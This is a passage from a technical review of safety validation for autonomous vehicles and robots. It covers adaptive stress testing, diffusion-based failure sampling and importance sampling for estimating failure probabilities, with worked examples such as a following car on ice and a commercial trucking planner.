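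The tester therefore has to set α high enough to make failures worthwhile, but a very high α makes the likelihood almost irrelevant. In a tuning run by Warner and colleagues, raising α from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of rollouts with collisions from 45% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360.

The reward in Corso and colleagues' survey has only a constant penalty for rollouts that end without a failure, so until the adversary causes its first failure, the reward does not distinguish near-failures from other safe rollouts. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also subtracts the miss distance, which serves the same purpose as the margin in black-box optimisation.

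Different learning algorithms can train the adversary. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and runs most rollouts from the promising branches while still trying less-explored ones. Warner and colleagues train a neural network instead.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Once an adversary finds one reliable way to cause a crash, it gains little by finding another. Diffusion-based failure sampling is meant to produce many different failures. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Each training example is a full sequence of disturbances. A program adds random values to the example in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then generate new sequences from purely random values.

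*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains the model in repeated rounds:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the expected distribution p(x), run a rollout with each and record its safety margin.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the sequences, such as the least safe 30% or 50%, falls below it.
3. Train the diffusion model on sequences paired with their margins, so that it can generate a sequence for a requested margin.
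4. Request margins between the threshold and failure, run the generated sequences and record the margins they actually produce.
5. Lower the threshold to match the new results, retrain on the least safe sequences collected so far and return to step 4. Stop when the threshold reaches failure.

Requesting a margin smaller than most of those seen so far speeds up the process. On a simple two-dimensional problem, it cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

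The benefit is clearest for a simulated lunar lander with errors in its position and orientation readings over 200 steps. The lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million random rollouts, so collecting enough failures for a comparison took 2 billion rollouts, or 520 days on one processor core. Both search methods had only 100,000 rollouts for training. Afterwards, 67% of the diffusion model's error sequences made the lander miss, compared with 91% for adaptive stress testing. But 88% of the failures in the random sample had a close match among the diffusion model's failures, while 3% had one among those from adaptive stress testing.

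These figures show that the generated failures resembled the true ones on the problems tested. The algorithm does not guarantee this, because it uses p(x) only for the first batch of sequences. Later rounds select by margin alone, so an unlikely type of failure could become too common among the results.

### Matching the method to what varies

If the parameters stay fixed for the whole rollout, as in the running example, black-box optimisation is usually enough. Karunakaran and colleagues search for dangerous combinations of fixed values in a scene where a pedestrian crosses the road. Their score combines collisions, the distance to the pedestrian and whether the car keeps a safe stopping distance. They argue that adaptive stress testing can make a pedestrian move in an unrealistic, jerky way, because nothing ties one step to the next. A fixed walking speed prevents this, but it also excludes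 pedestrians who hesitate and turn back, as real people do.

Adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling both suit errors that change at every step. Adaptive stress testing needs less varied training data to produce a first failure, while diffusion sampling is better for finding several kinds of failure. Sometimes the results show that the problem is simpler than it looked. For example, the lander's failures formed two groups, each close to a constant offset in the position and orientation readings, so a tester who knew this could search over two numbers instead of 400.

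Adaptive stress testing is the better choice when the opponent must react to the tested car, because its adversary chooses each move after the simulator has computed the previous one. The diffusion model generates the whole sequence of moves before the rollout begins, so a simulated driver following it cannot respond if the tested car brakes early.

For small problems, a tester can calculate the opponent's moves directly. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, work backwards from collisions to find v(s), the probability of a failure from each state s of the traffic. The opponent then chooses a disturbance x, which leads to state s′, with probability

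p(x) × v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose the lead driver brakes hard with probability 0.02, and the chance of a crash is 0.5 after hard braking and 0.001 otherwise. Then v(s), the overall chance of a crash, is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Hard braking accounts for 91% of that total, so the opponent brakes hard 91% of the time. Every rollout ends in a failure, and each failure appears in proportion to its true probability. But the method needs a table of all states. With 900 possible states per vehicle, two vehicles have 810,000 combinations and five have about 590 trillion. For five vehicles, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer therefore solve each pair separately and train a neural network to combine the answers, which makes the result approximate.

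### A commercial trucking planner

Most published tests of these methods used simple driving policies. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues, including researchers at Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, reported what they call the first use of both methods on a commercial driving system. In their main test, another vehicle cuts in front of a truck on a motorway, and the search shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

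They did not measure the errors of a real sensor. Instead, they chose a noise model that represents the worst performance a sensor specification would allow. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with these standard deviations in metres for a vehicle at a distance x ahead and y to the side:

σx = 1 + 0.02x and σy = 0.2 + 0.00625y

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead in the next lane, this means about 2 metres lengthwise and 0.22 metres sideways. Warner and colleagues reason that a sensor that meets the specification has smaller errors, so the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the simulation. This is plausible if the errors change independently at every step. But the model limits only the size of the errors, not how long they last, so a real sensor with smaller but persistent errors could still be more dangerous than the model.

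The noise was severe enough to defeat a simple policy. With random errors, the intelligent driver model collided in 40.1% of rollouts, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000. The search methods did find collisions:

| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation rollouts | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
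| Rollouts with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | not given | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision, without training | none found | $0.02 | $0.52 |

By the rule of three, 2,000 rollouts without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15% under this noise. The diffusion model's rate of 3.1% (nine collisions) is at least 20 times that. The model also caused collisions in 2.4% of its training rollouts, so it still compares favourably when those are included.

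The training total for adaptive stress testing doesn't include the rollouts used for tuning. Warner and colleagues tried 15 configurations for 300 rollouts each, or 4,500 in all. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how quickly the adversary changes its behaviour. The adversary caused collisions in 96% of rollouts at the default rate, but in 3% at a rate about three times higher. A team with a new planner may have to repeat this tuning, and a badly tuned adversary could make the planner look safe.

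#### Likelihood and variety

The failures the adversary found all followed a similar pattern. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away, all 200 rollouts still resulted in collisions, so the weakness is not limited to one exact distance. However, these collisions are all examples of the same weakness.

The diffusion model's collisions were more varied, less severe and, by the reported figures, far more likely. The average log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, which, taken literally, is a factor of 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability. A factor this large mostly reflects how many steps the sum includes. Because the sum stops at the collision, the comparison is fair only if both methods cause collisions after a similar number of steps.

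The same problem affects the claim that the diffusion failures were about as likely as ordinary random noise. For the random rollouts, Warner and colleagues summed the log-probabilities over the full duration. Under their noise model, each step of ordinary noise lowers the total by at least 1.2 on average. A rollout that ends early has fewer steps to lower its total, so if its total equals that of a full-length rollout, its noise was less likely per step. Comparing averages per step, or totals over the same number of steps, would show whether the claim is true.

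#### Four unavoidable collisions

Warner and colleagues classify four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which its brakes cannot do. They attribute the other five to the planner. Another ten rollouts came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but avoided it.

As with the earlier cut-in on ice, whether a collision is labelled "unavoidable" depends on when the calculation starts. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the required braking exceeds 7 m/s² once the gap is less than about 7 metres. In the rollouts that ended in such collisions, the required braking passed this limit an average of 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision typically fell below 1.5 seconds more than two seconds before impact. An earlier response might therefore have prevented some of the four collisions. To find out, engineers would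 have to rerun each one from an earlier point, with the truck braking as soon as the other vehicle began to move over.

#### Grouping failures by their noise

Engineers cannot tell what to repair from a list of several hundred collisions, so Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 failures from the adversary. Each failure is a list of position errors, with one pair for each time step. Principal component analysis finds a few basic patterns that can be added in different amounts to the average list to approximate each failure. A clustering algorithm then groups failures that have similar amounts of each pattern. Engineers can convert the centre of a group back into position errors to get one typical error sequence to replay.

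The sideways errors were similar in all the failures. The lengthwise errors varied more and formed three groups, though the three strongest patterns explained only 40% of their variation. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, which suggests that the planner is most sensitive to errors then. Replaying the typical sequences reproduced collisions in every scenario tested.

In these sequences, the adversary first needlessly shifted the other vehicle's perceived position to the right, although a collision requires the truck to perceive it too far to the left. This shift had nothing to do with the planner, and Warner and colleagues regard it as a side effect of how the adversary earns its reward. Engineers can check for such features by removing part of the sequence and seeing whether the collision still happens. The groups describe only the failures that the adversary found, which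 already covered a narrow range. Warner and colleagues did not test whether the same errors would cause a real truck to collide.

### How much a search result proves

The trucking study reports collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% for the same planner, manoeuvre and noise model. These rates depend on the search method and its tuning, so neither measures how often the truck would crash in use. In the car example, an adversary that has learned to combine ice, fog and hard braking causes a collision in half of its rollouts, which is 100,000 times P_F. A lower rate after a software update may therefore only mean that the adversary learned less well. If testers know how likely the search was to generate each case, they can weight the failures to estimate P_F, as the next section explains.

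A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. One task is to find throttle and brake inputs that make a simulated car reach a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. Random sampling and two of the tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, each made ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations and found none. Another tool, FReaK, succeeded in all ten attempts after an average of about five simulations. It fits a simpler model to the system and searches that model first; a later section covers this approach. A tester with only the first three methods could have run 45,000 simulations and wrongly concluded that the car cannot reach 120 within 20 seconds.

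When a search finds no failures, testers can learn how much that result means by planting a fault in the policy. For example, they could make the following car ignore the lead car's braking for half a second in fog and check whether the search finds the resulting collisions. If the search misses them, its failure to find anything in the original policy is little evidence that the policy is safe. If it finds them, it can probably find similar faults, though perhaps not different ones.

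Some failures that a search finds may not be worth fixing. For example, a car might collide only after a hundred extreme sensor errors in a row. Preventing that collision could require the car to brake whenever its readings are slightly uncertain, which would cause other accidents. Supporters of these methods reply that the search can account for likelihood and aim for variety, so that engineers see a range of realistic failures instead of one extremely unlikely case.

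The evidence supports this reply only in part. Adaptive stress testing rewards likely failures, but in the trucking study the diffusion model found failures that were more likely, according to the reported totals. Rewarding likelihood does not guarantee that training will find the best solution. The likelihood is also only as accurate as the disturbance model, which can make lasting errors look far rarer than they are.

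The variety of failures a search finds is easier to check on a test problem, where long random runs can show what the search missed. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple probability distribution to the worst cases. In one driving scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two common types and too many of a rare one. Engineers who set priorities by counting those failures would have fixed the wrong problem first. For a policy that almost never fails, random runs produce too few failures for this check.

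### Turning failures into repairs

After a search, engineers have to decide which failures are real, which belong together and which to repair first. They start by reproducing each one. The ARCH competition requires entrants to submit the exact inputs behind every reported failure, and organisers rerun them with a separate program. In 2025, the program rejected some valid failures because the file format had rounded a throttle value of just under 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, a value the rules did not allow. Engineers should therefore save inputs at full precision, along with the random seed and the software versions.

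Rerunning a failure with the same seed checks that it was recorded correctly. Rerunning it with new seeds shows how often the policy fails at that setting. A car following another in icy fog with hard braking could fail half the time and still get through five new rollouts safely one time in 32, so engineers should keep the case and run more rollouts even if all five end safely.

Engineers can next check whether the failure is plausible by comparing the disturbances with recorded sensor errors or traffic, and by checking that the simulated vehicles obey the laws of physics. They can also shrink the disturbances step by step until the failure disappears. If a collision first found with a 5-metre position error still occurs with an error of half a metre, the original failure was an exaggerated version of a realistic problem. If the collision needs the full 5 metres, engineers can record it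 and leave it unfixed, unless it exposes a programming error that is easy to fix.

Grouping failures prevents one fault from filling the list. The adversary in the trucking study caused about 284 collisions in 300 rollouts, but engineers would learn little more from the last 200 than from the first few. It makes sense to rank groups by how often their conditions occur in use and how severe the collisions are, rather than by number of cases, which mainly reflects where the search was concentrated.

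After a repair, engineers need to test the case that failed and new cases around it. As Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer point out, a fixed set of difficult scenarios misses any failure outside it. A repair can also fit the known case too closely. For example, if engineers made the following car brake earlier only when friction is exactly 0.1, it would pass the old test and still crash at 0.12. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate in icy fog with hard braking has fallen from 50% to below 1%, they need about 300 new rollouts under those conditions without a collision.

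The repair may also have created failures elsewhere. The old adversary learned to exploit the old policy, so engineers have to train a new adversary. Lee and colleagues compare the two versions more directly by running them in parallel and rewarding the adversary for situations in which only the new version fails. They used this method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was due to replace. Such a search might show that braking earlier in icy fog also makes the following car stop for harmless patches of mist on dry roads, where a driver behind may not expect it.

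## Estimating the failure probability by importance sampling

To estimate P_F by importance sampling, the tester draws θ from a proposal distribution q(θ) that favours dangerous conditions, so that failures are common, and multiplies each failure by the importance weight w(θ) = p(θ)/q(θ). For the following car, this cuts the rollouts needed for a 10% relative error from 20 million to about 1,500. A poorly chosen proposal can produce a narrow interval around an estimate that is far too low.

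### The weighted estimate

Suppose the tester switches on ice, fog and hard braking independently, each with probability one half. Each of the eight settings then has probability 1/8. The failing setting occurs in one rollout in eight and the car collides in half of those, so one rollout in 16 ends in a collision. Each collision has weight 0.00001 / 0.125 = 0.00008. If 94 of 1,500 rollouts end in a collision, the estimate is 94 × 0.00008 / 1,500, or about 0.000005.

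For n rollouts, the general formula is:

estimate of P_F = (1/n) × Σ w(θ) c(θ, z), summed over the rollouts.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated tests is exactly P_F. The expected contribution of a single rollout shows why:

Σ q(θ) × [p(θ)/q(θ)] × f(θ) = Σ p(θ) f(θ) = P_F

The proposal cancels out of the estimate's expected value as long as q(θ) is above zero wherever the policy can fail. If q(θ) is zero for dry roads, the estimate will leave out every collision on them, no matter how many rollouts the tester runs.

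Errors in p(θ), such as treating ice and fog as independent, make the weights wrong. The tester can correct them by recalculating the weights, without new rollouts, because f(θ) has not changed. The tester can also reweight the same rollouts to estimate the failure probability in a colder region.

Since c is always 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the variance of the estimate is:

variance = [Σ p(θ)² f(θ) / q(θ) − P_F²] / n

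In the example, the sum is 16 times P_F². The relative error is therefore √(15/n), which reaches 10% at 1,500 rollouts.

### Why the best proposal contains a square root

The sum in the variance formula is the average, under q, of the square of p(θ)√f(θ)/q(θ). An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which here is (Σ p(θ)√f(θ))² for any proposal. The two are equal only if p(θ)√f(θ)/q(θ) is the same at every setting. The best proposal is therefore:

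q(θ) proportional to p(θ) × √f(θ)

Uesato and colleagues prove this result for the case where some randomness remains inside the rollout. For the following car, the best proposal always draws ice, fog and hard braking together. Half of the rollouts then end in a collision, so the relative error is √(1/n), or 10% with 100 rollouts. The remaining error comes from the sensor noise, which the tester does not control.

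The square root matters when failure rates differ between settings. Suppose two settings are equally probable, and the policy always fails at the first but only once in 100 rollouts at the second. A proposal proportional to p(θ)f(θ) would give the second setting 1% of the rollouts. The sample would contain very few failures from that setting, and each would have 100 times the weight of a failure from the first. The best proposal gives the second setting 9% of the rollouts and needs 19 rollouts instead of 98 to reach a relative error of 10%.

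If θ determines the outcome, f(θ) is either 0 or 1 and the square root has no effect. Every rollout under the best proposal then fails and has a weight of exactly P_F, so a single rollout is enough to compute P_F. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing which settings make the policy fail and how probable they are.

### A second type of failure

Suppose the car also collides once in 100,000 rollouts on a dry road in clear weather with a normal lead driver, perhaps because of a rare software fault. That setting has probability 0.92169, so the new collisions add about 0.0000092 to P_F, raising it to about 0.000014.

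A tester who still gives each condition a probability of one half runs only about 188 of the 1,500 rollouts at the ordinary setting. There is a 99.8% chance that none of those 188 includes the new type of collision. The tester then reports a failure probability of 0.000005, with a 95% interval from about 0.000004 to 0.000006, although the true value is nearly three times as high.

The estimate is still unbiased, because in the other 0.2% of tests it is high enough to balance the usual underestimate. A collision at the ordinary setting has a weight of about 7.4, so a single one raises the estimate to 0.005, or 350 times the true P_F. But the tester normally runs the test only once, and so will probably get an underestimate.

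The second type of failure also changes which method is best. The table gives the number of rollouts needed for a relative error of 10%:

| Sampling method | Collisions only in icy fog with hard braking | Collisions at the ordinary setting as well |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 20 million | 7.0 million |
| Each condition with probability one half | 1,500 | 34 million |
| Half of the rollouts from that proposal, half from p(θ) | 3,100 | 8.0 million |
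| Best possible proposal | 100 | 4.2 million |

The proposal that was 13,000 times as efficient as random sampling is now only about a fifth as efficient as random sampling. Even the best proposal reduces the number of rollouts needed by less than half, because the new collisions depend on z and no choice of θ makes them frequent. To do much better, the tester would have to control part of what happens inside the rollout, for example by choosing the sensor errors at each step.

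### Checking a weighted estimate

A common check is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size of the 1,500 rollouts is about 220, so they represent everyday driving roughly as well as 220 random rollouts would. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether or not the car can fail at the ordinary setting. It can also be high when the test misses most settings. If all 100 rollouts come from icy fog with hard braking, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, even though the test has skipped seven of the eight settings. The average weight reveals this problem, because it should be close to 1 if the proposal covers all conditions, and here it is 0.00001.

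Testers should also check the largest weights among all rollouts, including the safe ones. Here the largest weight is 7.4, at the ordinary setting, where the 188 safe rollouts rule out only failure rates above about 1.6%. The data are therefore compatible with a P_F of more than 0.01. The reported interval does not account for this possibility because it reflects only the collisions that occurred.

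The tester can limit the weights by drawing from the proposal q(θ) with probability α and from the operating distribution p(θ) otherwise. The weight is then p(θ) / [αq(θ) + (1 − α)p(θ)], which cannot exceed 1/(1 − α). If α is one half, no weight is above 2, and the test needs at most about twice as many rollouts as random sampling. But the new failures are still hard to find, and 3,100 rollouts from the mixture have a 1.6% chance of including one.

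Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test of the same size in parallel. If it produces several failures, the tester uses the random estimate, and otherwise the weighted one. This at most doubles the number of rollouts, but it doesn't protect the tester of the following car, because 1,500 random rollouts would almost certainly all be safe too. It would take about 325,000 random rollouts to have a 95% chance of including one of the new collisions. Developers may already have that many from routine testing, and can use them for this check if the policy hasn't changed since.

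### Moving towards failures in stages

In the running example, a tester could guess a useful proposal from the list of conditions. But with dozens of continuous parameters, the tester usually has to derive the proposal from earlier rollouts. The cross-entropy method starts with random rollouts, selects those with the smallest safety margins and fits a new distribution to them.

In 1,000 random rollouts of the following car, about 10 have ice, 50 have fog and 20 have hard braking. Each condition shortens the gap, so nearly all of these rollouts are among the 100 with the smallest gaps. Of those 100, about 10% have ice, 50% have fog and 20% have hard braking. If the tester uses these shares as the new probabilities, all three conditions coincide in 1% of rollouts instead of 0.001%, and the next 1,000 include about five collisions. The tester then repeats the process, weighting the selected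 rollouts so that failures that are likely in real driving count more in the fit.

The proposal can overfit the selected rollouts. If they all have hard braking, the fitted probability of hard braking becomes 1, and the proposal no longer covers normal drivers. Keeping every probability between, for example, 5% and 95% avoids this. The fitted distribution may also be too simple. If a car failed only on ice in clear weather and in fog on dry roads, independent probabilities of one half for ice and fog would put half of the rollouts in icy fog or in clear, dry conditions.

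Splitting also works through intermediate margins, but it estimates P_F as a product of larger probabilities. For a series of shrinking gaps g₁, g₂ and so on, down to zero:

P(collision) = P(gap < g₁) × P(gap < g₂, given gap < g₁) × …

Suppose the tester chooses five gap thresholds so that 10% of the rollouts at each stage get below the threshold, and half of the rollouts that get below the fifth end in a collision. The estimated collision probability is then 0.1⁵ × 0.5 = 0.000005. At each stage, the tester copies the rollouts that got below the current threshold, changes their conditions slightly and runs them again. The tester keeps a change only if the gap stays below the threshold, and is more likely to keep it if the new conditions are more probable. About 28,000 rollouts would give a relative error of 10% if they were all independent, but the tester needs more in practice because the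 copies resemble one another.

Splitting needs no importance weights, because the rollouts at each stage follow the operating distribution restricted to small gaps. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists splitting, which it calls subset sampling, among the alternatives to random sampling when each model run is computationally demanding. *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, 2021) covers a gradient-guided version of a related method called bridge sampling.

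Both the cross-entropy method and splitting depend on the safety margin. If the software fault on dry roads occurs without warning while the gap is still 25 metres, the rollouts that come closest to it look like any other safe drive, so the first selection would discard most of them.

### Learning from weaker policies

Some tests only record whether the policy failed, which gives these methods very little information. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical version fell once in 110,000 episodes. They estimate that fitting a proposal to the finished policy's failures would take significantly more than 300,000 further episodes.

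They solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the policy was worse. Each training episode provides a starting condition θ, the version of the policy and the outcome. A neural network trained on these records predicts the probability of failure at any θ for any version. To test the final policy, they draw many starting conditions from p(θ), which takes almost no computation, and run the policy from each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. This produces the best proposal distribution if the predictions are right. If they are wrong but always above zero, the estimate is still unbiased, but less precise.

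To search for a single failure, the program instead draws a large batch of conditions and runs the one with the highest predicted failure rate. The second task was a racing game in which the track's shape varied and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, and the number needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the truth:

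| Task | Random sampling | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate P_F, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate P_F, driving | 11,000 | 750 |

The gain is much smaller for estimation than for search because a search needs only one failure, while an estimate has to include every type of failure in the right proportion. The episode counts also leave out the time spent training the predictor, which was 70 minutes for the humanoid search. The search itself took 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for a random search. Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid, and for one of the five policies it found none.

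The predictor also helps to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. In the random test, 36 versions never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The weighted test soon identified the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the random test's choice. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so simply taking the last version would not have been safe.

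#### The assumption of related failures

The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar situations to the final one. In the simplest case, the failure rate is a product:

f(θ, version) = g(θ) × h(version)

g describes how difficult each condition is, and h describes how unreliable each version is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides examples of difficult conditions 100 times as fast. Errors in the predictor's estimate of h do no harm, because multiplying all the predicted rates by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged.

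For the following car, early versions of the policy might collide in any icy fog, and the predictor would correctly point to the remaining failures there. But if the last update introduced a software fault, the final policy would also fail in conditions that the predictor rates as safe, and the weighted test would probably miss those failures.

Uesato and colleagues could check for this by comparing their estimates with results from 20 million random episodes on the humanoid task and 5 million on the driving task. The results agreed closely, which is good evidence that the predictor missed no important type of failure in these two tasks. They also designed the humanoid predictor to give higher failure rates for conditions unlike any in its training data. A team testing a car usually can't run enough random episodes to make this comparison, which is why it would use importance sampling.

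### Why weights become unstable over many steps

If the tester changes the traffic or the sensor noise at every step, each step has its own ratio of probabilities, and the weight of the rollout is the product of these ratios. Suppose the lead driver brakes hard at any step with probability 0.02, and the proposal raises this to 0.1. A step with hard braking then has a ratio of 0.2, and any other step has a ratio of about 1.09.

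Even with these modest numbers, the effective sample size shrinks by about 7% with each step. After 20 steps, 1,000 rollouts give an effective sample size of about 250. After 200 steps, a million rollouts give an effective sample size of about one. A typical 200-step rollout has a weight of about 0.00000005, but the average weight is still 1 because of extremely rare rollouts with enormous weights, which a test of realistic size never includes.

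Mixing some of the operating distribution into every step still allows the weight of a rollout to grow with its length. If the operating distribution makes up 1% of the proposal at each step, a single ratio can be as high as 100, and the product of two can reach 10,000. To cap the weight of a whole rollout, the tester has to choose at the start whether all of its steps will follow the proposal or the operating distribution, and calculate the weight from the probability of the whole sequence under the mixture. The other remedy is to change the distribution at as few steps as possible.

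### From highway scenarios to a car on a test track

Driving research also moved from sampling parameters for whole rollouts to sampling individual steps. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system in a simulated highway scenario using adaptive importance sampling, the family of methods that includes the cross-entropy method. This estimated the accident probability 2 to 20 times as fast as random sampling.

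In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger gains. They trained a neural network to control the vehicles around the tested car. These vehicles usually drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous move with a probability set by the network. Feng and colleagues calculate whether a crash is possible within about the next second, and train the network only on steps where it is. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this excluded 99.78% of steps from training. At the excluded steps the vehicles can follow the normal traffic model, where the ratio is 1, so only a few ratios affect each weight.

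On that stretch, the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million ordinary rollouts. Measuring this rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary rollouts, but only 91,000 on average with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the saving was smaller than that because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would have been enough for the same precision, whereas 91,000 rollouts contain about 290.

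Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million ordinary rollouts, and the weighted crash rates matched within the test's precision. But at the measured rate, those rollouts contain only about 37 crashes, so the agreement is convincing for the total crash rate and much less so for each of the four crash types.

One version of Feng and colleagues' training failed in the same way as the software fault example. When the network being trained also chose the traffic for its own practice rollouts, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by generating the practice traffic with a separate, fixed rule.

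The advantage fell to about 940 times on trips of 25 kilometres. Longer trips contain more critical steps, and a crash is more likely during them, which leaves less to gain from importance sampling. That is about the length of an average one-way commute in the United States, so the 25-kilometre figure may be a better guide to everyday driving.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each by ordinary testing. Using a real car makes the vehicle dynamics more credible, but the result still depends on the traffic model. The tests varied the traffic and the roads but not the weather, so they would have missed the following car's failures on ice and in fog.

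### A four-legged robot on uneven ground

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used step-by-step weights to measure how often a simulated walking robot fails. The policy controls the legs of a Go2, a four-legged robot. At each step, the simulator places a bump or hollow in the robot's path, choosing from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. The researchers trained a network to score how likely each combination is to cause a failure. The proposal favours high scores and includes 1% uniform sampling. If no score is above 0.3, the simulator chooses uniformly, and the ratio for that step is 1.

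The program also tracks the product of the ratios during each rollout. In a related test with a simulated robot arm, it returned to uniform sampling whenever the product fell below 0.01. This keeps a rollout from ending with such a small weight that a failure would hardly count. The switch doesn't bias the estimate, because the program calculates the weight from the probabilities used at each step.

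About 120,000 weighted rollouts gave a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy. The same number of random rollouts would have produced about 43 failures, enough for a relative error of about 15%, so random sampling would have been practical too. The weighted test contained at least 681 failures, but they carry different weights, so the precision of the estimate can't be judged from their number alone.

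The test then compared this policy with an improved system that switches to a specially trained policy when the scores are high. The improved system's failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000, which is 59% lower. However, the same network selected the training data and the test cases and controlled the switching. If the network wrongly scores some terrain as safe, the special policy gets little training on that terrain, the robot doesn't switch to it there, and the test seldom includes that terrain. A separate random test of both systems would check for this, and it is practical at these failure rates.

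He and colleagues also used importance weights in a physical experiment in which a robot arm put a banana on a plate. In 50 trials, the original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The effective sample size was only 12.44, yet 50 random trials at the same failure rate would have given a wider interval, roughly 2% to 20%. A low effective sample size therefore doesn't mean the failure estimate is poor, because the trials may be concentrated where failures occur. But the interval comes from resampling the 50 observed trials, so it cannot account for a type of failure that didn't occur in them.

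### Guarantees for a limited number of rollouts

The usual confidence interval for a weighted estimate relies on the variance within the sample, which is misleading if the sample lacks an important type of failure. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that allows for this. In the form that their proof gives, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β:

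P_F ≤ estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β) / n) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest weight any setting can have. The last term covers failures that have a large weight but didn't occur in the test.

After the 1,500 rollouts of the following car, W is 7.4 and the last term is about 0.04 at 95% confidence. The limit is correct even with the software fault, but it is more than 8,000 times the estimate of 0.000005. A better proposal would not help much, because the average weight is 1 for any proposal that covers all conditions. W therefore cannot be below 1, and the last term is at least 8.6/n. Showing that P_F is below 0.00001 would take at least 861,000 rollouts, whereas a random test would need 300,000 if none of them failed.

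The method does better when failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a car that has to brake behind another car. They took the starting positions and speeds that should be safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at 3 m/s². This second car collided from 0.845% of these starting conditions, all close to the edge of the supposedly safe region. The gap between their upper limit and the true failure probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with close to 1/√n for the standard limit from random sampling.

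In a second test, with a simulated quadrotor, the weighted method had only a small advantage over random sampling. After a million rollouts, the weighted method gave a limit of 1.38% and random sampling gave 1.43%, for a true rate of about 1.37%. The learned failure region had missed some failures. The failure rates in both tests are more than 1,000 times the following car's P_F, so these tests don't show that the method works for failures that rare.

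Another way to reduce the number of rollouts is to prove that the policy is safe in most conditions and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the saving for ordinary software. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in a billion runs, sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers everything except a region with probability w, sampling in that region takes only w times as many runs. If w is below one in a billion, no sampling is necessary.

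Suppose engineers could prove that the following car never collides on a dry road. Icy roads have probability 0.01, so showing that P_F is below 0.00001 would take about 3,000 safe rollouts on ice instead of 300,000 in all conditions. The proof would also rule out the software fault at the ordinary setting, which the weighted test is almost certain to miss. Such a proof is more realistic for a simple backup controller that takes over on dry roads than for a large neural network. The calculation assumes that w is known exactly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* leaves to future work the case where the operating distribution is an estimate.

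## Predicting failures with a fitted model

Importance sampling cuts the following car's test to about 1,500 rollouts. On one machine, that takes 25 minutes if each rollout takes a second, but about two months if each takes an hour. A surrogate model can reduce the number of rollouts further by using each one to predict the outcome at neighbouring settings, but only if neighbouring settings have similar outcomes.

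### A Gaussian process with one parameter

All the methods in this section use a Gaussian process as their surrogate. A Gaussian process models the outcomes at different settings as jointly normal, with a higher correlation between outcomes at nearby settings. Given the rollouts so far, it predicts the outcome at every other setting and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

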